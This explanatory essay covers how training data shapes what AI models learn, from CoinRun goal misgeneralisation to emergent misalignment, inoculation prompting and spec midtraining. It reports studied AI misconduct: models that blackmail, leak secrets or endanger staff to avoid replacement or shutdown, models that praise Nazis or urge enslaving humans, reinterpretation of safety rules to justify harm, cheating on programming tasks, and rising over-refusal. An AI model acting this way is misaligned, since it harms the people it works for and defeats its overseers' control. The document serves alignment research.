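A developer who knows the correct reward can still end up with a system that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent learned by playing rather than from demonstrations, but its training left open which goal to adopt, much as demonstrations do.

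The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the obstacles varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

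The goals "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all fit the training equally well. To tell the last two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to go right. Yet the part of the system that estimates how promising each position is rated positions just before the wall highest. The system therefore didn't have a single consistent goal, even though its behaviour in training looked purposeful.

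In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour more important than shape, so the preference must have come from the design of the network or the way it learned. A system learning morality from demonstrations might likewise have a built-in tendency to favour one feature over another, and its developers would not notice as long as the two features appeared together.

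The amount of variety needed in training depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it in the test, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

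The 2% figure is encouraging for moral learning because cases where following a rule doesn't serve its purpose are often rare. However, CoinRun's rewards contained no errors, whereas rare moral exceptions can be hard to distinguish from mistakes in the demonstrations.

A developer can also search for the informative cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a second program that searches for training levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that the agent scores much less than it could have. An agent that always goes right gets nothing when the coin is on the left, when it could have had the full reward, so the second program will favour such levels. Searching for low scores would be less effective, because the program could pick levels on which no agent can score well.

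This approach reduces goal misgeneralisation without anyone having to predict that the coin's position will be the problem. But the training program can score every new level because the game specifies what the coin is worth. A program could invent unfamiliar moral situations just as easily, but someone would still have to work out the right thing to do in each.

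## Training examples that come with a setting or with reasons

The agent in CoinRun learned to run to the right because nothing in its training distinguished that goal from getting the coin. A developer training a language model can address this kind of ambiguity by adding text to existing examples instead of finding new ones. The text can describe an example's setting or explain why the conduct in it was right. Experiments since 2025 show that such additions can completely change what a model learns, though not always in the way the developer intended.

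### The same code with and without a request

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant always wrote code with security flaws. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the assistant never warned the user about them. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

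The fine-tuned models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, a repost of a news report, says GPT-4o gave troubling answers to about 20% of non-coding questions. Betley and co-authors called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad conduct leads to much broader misconduct.

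*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as preparing a class on security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

So training on the same answers had different effects depending on the requests that came with them. If someone had deleted the teachers' requests, the answers would still have been an accurate record of what the assistant wrote. But they would have been isolated examples, and models trained on them would probably have become malicious.

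Betley and co-authors suggested that the request matters because it explains the code without malice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you are 99% sure a programmer is honest, and that honest programmers write insecure code by mistake 5% of the time while malicious ones write it 90% of the time. One insecure program raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 15%, and a second raises it to about 77%. But if a teacher asked for insecure code, and both kinds of programmer would supply it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1% however many programs you see. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect on a model that has read a lot about both kinds of people, though it isn't literally this calculation.

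The stated purpose gave less protection than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. After training on the teachers' requests, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles, for example, it replied that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either format.

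Another of their experiments trained GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when they said they were bored on a road trip.

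These models had learned to depend on the wrong parts of the context. A teacher's request is a good reason to write insecure code but not to insult women, and a fishing trip has no bearing on whether to give someone harmful advice. The training examples gave the models no way to tell which parts of the setting justified the conduct and which merely accompanied it.

### Why bad conduct spreads

One explanation is that the training brings out a character the model had already learned in pretraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

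The researchers at OpenAI then compared the model's internal activations before and after such training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into components people can often interpret. One component seemed to represent a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four open models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination.

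A second explanation is that the training removes restraints. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* compares a chatbot's safety training to a superego that fine-tuning has broken. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also attributes the effect to eroded safety training. But Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It showed a great deal of general misalignment after they trained it on bad advice, having shown none before. A loss of safety training can't explain this, although it might add to the effect in other models.

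Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer it was, the worse the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in a different format while keeping their content the same, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

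This fits the fishing trips and classroom messages well. It also rules out the idea that training simply makes the model equally bad everywhere. But the model could still have learned a bad persona that comes out more strongly when a question resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models may learn conditional personas like this.

Further training can reverse much of the damage, but it may also hide some of it. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment they measured. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models then looked almost perfectly well behaved, but when the researchers asked for answers in the format of a computer program, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the format.

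### Inoculation prompting

Developers can try to control what a model learns from flawed examples by making a request like the teacher's. In inoculation prompting, they add a system prompt, a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, to the training examples. This prompt asks for the unwanted trait, and developers leave it out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the example of maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. To teach only the capitals, they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When tested without that instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

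They think this works by making the trait less surprising. If a model gives the next piece of text in an example a probability of p, the usual training method raises that text's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The push towards Spanish is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, which is about 20 times weaker. Because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training puts little pressure on the model to change its default behaviour.

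The same reasoning explains a remedy for emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples, and the resulting models were much less misaligned when the instruction was absent, though they still wrote insecure code. An instruction describing the code's subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed, so the effect depended on what the instruction said.

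The remedy also worked on examples that weren't harmful. Tan and colleagues found that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, could make it broadly misaligned. Telling the model during training that it was evil reduced the effect. They suggest that the model treats such tastes as a sign of bad intent. If so, a model can learn a moral lesson from examples that involve no wrongdoing.

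Inoculated models have the same weakness as the models trained on teachers' requests. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt, gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and a model trained on secure code didn't.

Another test used 90 facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a love of Wagner, that together pointed to Adolf Hitler. A model trained on them said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the same format as the training examples. To prevent this, Dubiński and colleagues included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in training. Nine of the ten models they trained hardly ever gave that name without the instruction but nearly always did with it. Some also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an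 instruction that means the opposite but shares most of the words.

Developers can reduce these side effects by having the model write its own training answers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. Repeating the instruction after training produced 21.6% misaligned answers to the standard questions when another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. A stated setting can prevent a bad general lesson, but developers can't assume that the model has understood the setting as a justification.

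### Documents that explain the examples

A developer can also explain good examples before the model sees them. Several companies publish a model spec or constitution, a document that states how their models should behave and sometimes why. Normally, a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations that fit the document. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, first trained models on a large and varied set of artificial documents that discussed the spec, then on the conversations.

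They demonstrated the effect with cheese:

1. They wrote two specs that explained the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One explained them by the value of affordable things, and the other by a liking for American ones.
2. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on documents about the first spec, and another copy on documents about the second.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.
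4. They tested both on subjects that the conversations hadn't covered.

The first model preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models were trained on the same cheese examples, so the examples couldn't have caused this difference. They still had an effect, since models trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

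The earlier example of the borrowed item showed that a stated reason can eliminate far more candidate rules than a verdict alone. The cheese experiment is good evidence that language models can benefit from reasons in this way, even when the reasons appear separately from the examples. But affordability and patriotism are familiar ideas, and a small model may apply them to a new subject more easily than it would apply a principle about when to break a promise.

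A more demanding test put models in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning conversations were short and included no such tasks. The spec explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgment and why a model should be wary of thinking that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

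The table shows how often two open models misbehaved. The comparison method, based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, fine-tuned them on good answers with written reasoning, but not on the explanatory documents.

| Model | Original rate | Answers with reasoning, no documents | Documents and good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents helped the older model a great deal and the newer one modestly. Li, Wichers and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that, with the documents, models could do equally well with 10 to 60 times less conversational data.

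With enough data, however, ordinary training of Qwen3-32B on answers with reasoning caught up. Both methods brought misconduct close to zero, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. Perhaps the documents add nothing once a model has been trained on enough worked reasoning, or they might still do better on a harder test. The result suggests that developers can make up for a lack of explanatory documents by using many more examples, as long as those examples contain reasons.

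### Explained values and more detailed rules

A developer who lengthens a spec can explain its existing rules or add more detailed ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared these options using three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules and what they required. The second also explained the values behind them. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The researchers used the same amount of training data for each spec.

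Both longer specs reduced misconduct in the email test. The clearest difference between them was in policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify harming someone.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explained values | 2% | 0% |

This supports the idea that someone who knows what a rule is for is less likely to twist it, as one would expect from Väyrynen's account of hedged principles. But subrules helped too, and the difference between 2% and 0% on Qwen3-32B is too small to mean much.

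Real life might also favour one approach more clearly than the test does. All the scenarios involved a model protecting itself or its goals, a danger that spec writers can anticipate and cover with subrules. Explanations should be most useful in cases that nobody foresaw, such as the first time a paramedic asks a chatbot for a stranger's address. On the other hand, violations of a precise rule are easier to spot than violations of a vague value, which can seem to permit almost anything.

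### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic reported a similar comparison on its own models in May 2026. Earlier versions of its chatbot, Claude, had sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. For example, a model might find out that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, then threaten to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people.

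In tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, an AI model's average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% after a first round of training on about 10,000 examples of an AI model resisting similar temptations.

Next, the researchers generated new answers while instructing the model to be transparent, respect rules and think carefully about its role, then removed these instructions before training. In the new answers, the model resisted the same kinds of temptation but discussed ethics more. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%.

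In the most efficient dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the AI faced no temptations itself. In one example, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asked whether to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude recommended finding out why an earlier automated response had cut off 47,000 customers, and suggested faster approval for some measures. The table compares the datasets by size in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

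| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Resisting temptation, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting temptation with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice dataset worked as well as one 28 times its size, even though it only trained the model to advise others and the test required the model to act for itself. This is encouraging, given the gap between Mythos 5's judgment and its conduct. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

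The quality of the advice was crucial. One copy of Claude wrote an initial answer, and another rewrote it after being given the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. When they instead left out a separate step that improved the users' questions, misconduct rose only to 2%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an example matter more than the action. Their results support this, but none of these comparisons changes only the reasons. An answer written under an instruction to be honest may also be more cautious, more open or more deferential. Rewriting an answer can change its recommendation as well as its explanation. Even the plain demonstrations sometimes included reasons. In one, a model refused to sabotage a rival because doing so would compromise its integrity.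 A cleaner experiment would keep every action and recommendation fixed and remove only the explanations.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. The stories could describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions, and most were unrelated to blackmail. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had learned much about Claude's values without fully adopting them.

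### Rewarding the same conversations differently

A developer can also give a model reasons indirectly, through the standard used to score its answers. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that did this. The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

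In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter before an important visitor arrives in 50 minutes. Most of the robots are busy, and changing the lights means updating their software. The criteria favour the least risky solution that works, such as making a reversible update to a few idle robots. This rewards a model for handling the risk well, whereas a bare comparison between two answers might teach it to be brief or to refuse software updates.

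Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's normal reinforcement learning data with these conversations. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Two further experiments help explain the improvement. In the first, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for good conduct rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This shows that good conduct can spread from one subject to others, as bad conduct does in emergent misalignment.

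In the second, the researchers used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. Scores didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas they had on seven when the criteria targeted the beneficial traits. The conversations alone weren't enough, because what the model learned from them depended on how its answers were judged, much as a student's request for an essay calls for different answers from a tutor and a ghostwriter.

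Some of the improvement might come from excessive caution. The model refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday ones, up from 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused, their model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products, so it is less likely to have merely learned to recognise artificial tests.

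Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the new tests may be less new than they look. A question about a medical citation and a programming task have little in common on the surface, but both can test honesty. The model may have learned honesty in one field and applied it in another. That would be a considerable achievement, but a different one from working out that an unfamiliar feature, such as a lender's state of mind, matters morally.

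### Reasons as further examples

A document that explains a value often contains examples of someone acting on it, so the explanation may help partly by supplying more examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an imaginary world where an AI model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews who have had fewer voyages.

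The researchers trained models on documents about the charter, then on voyages where the charter and cost favoured the same crew. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. So far, this agrees with the result of the cheese experiment.

Baines and colleagues then wrote a version of the charter training with seven clauses in the documents but only five in the fine-tuning examples. They measured how often models followed the other two:

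| Model | Without charter documents | With charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents helped, but not enough to make the models reliable. The documents also included examples of AI models following the two clauses. When the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models, so part of the benefit had come from the examples.

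This seriously challenges the idea that models can learn conduct from explanations alone. It is weaker evidence about reasons, because much of the charter is fairly arbitrary. When crews have had equally few voyages, for instance, priority depends on how long each has waited, then how many times it has been deferred, then its place in a register. Moral explanations are useful precisely when the right conduct follows from them, and nobody could work out that order from understanding that the charter is meant to be fair.

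A small share of conflicting examples could also override the documents. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air then followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts, down from 90%, despite training on 190 million tokens of charter data. In conversation, it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

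Isolated examples could do the same damage by accident. Suppose that in 2% of the voyages, the crew preferred under the charter had fallen ill and nobody recorded it. The assistant would have been right to choose another crew, but in the record its choice would look like a decision to save money. These few examples might teach the model to ignore the charter, because the other examples fit both motives and couldn't correct the mistake. To prevent this, the developer would have to record the illness as well as state the reason in a separate document.

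The kind of later training matters too. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on documents about AI systems behaving badly. After reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, the two models' average scores on tests of conduct during tasks did not differ significantly. The documents described fictional choices and didn't explain a model spec, and the later training contained no safety examples that the documents could have helped the models to interpret. The result is compatible with Anthropic's success, but it shows that training on documents about good conduct isn't always enough.

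### Choosing the reasons

The cheese experiment worked equally well in principle for two unrelated values. The researchers had written both explanations for the preference for cream cheese, so they could not use the preference itself to determine which was correct. In moral training, someone likewise has to decide why the conduct in an example is right before they can explain it to a model.

Decisions about which values and reasons to teach a model can be controversial. Writing a spec that uses Buddhist ideas to encourage calm about being replaced means taking a position on how much a model's continued existence should matter to it. People at Anthropic wrote the constitution used for the company's advice dataset, and Claude revised the answers to fit it. OpenAI's researchers chose their 15 traits from concerns in earlier work on alignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the traits are only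 a starting point and that society should help decide which values AI systems ought to have.

A wrong explanation can be hard to detect because it may fit all the ordinary cases. If a developer taught a model that lying is wrong only because it damages trust, the mistake might not appear until someone asked about a lie that nobody could discover.
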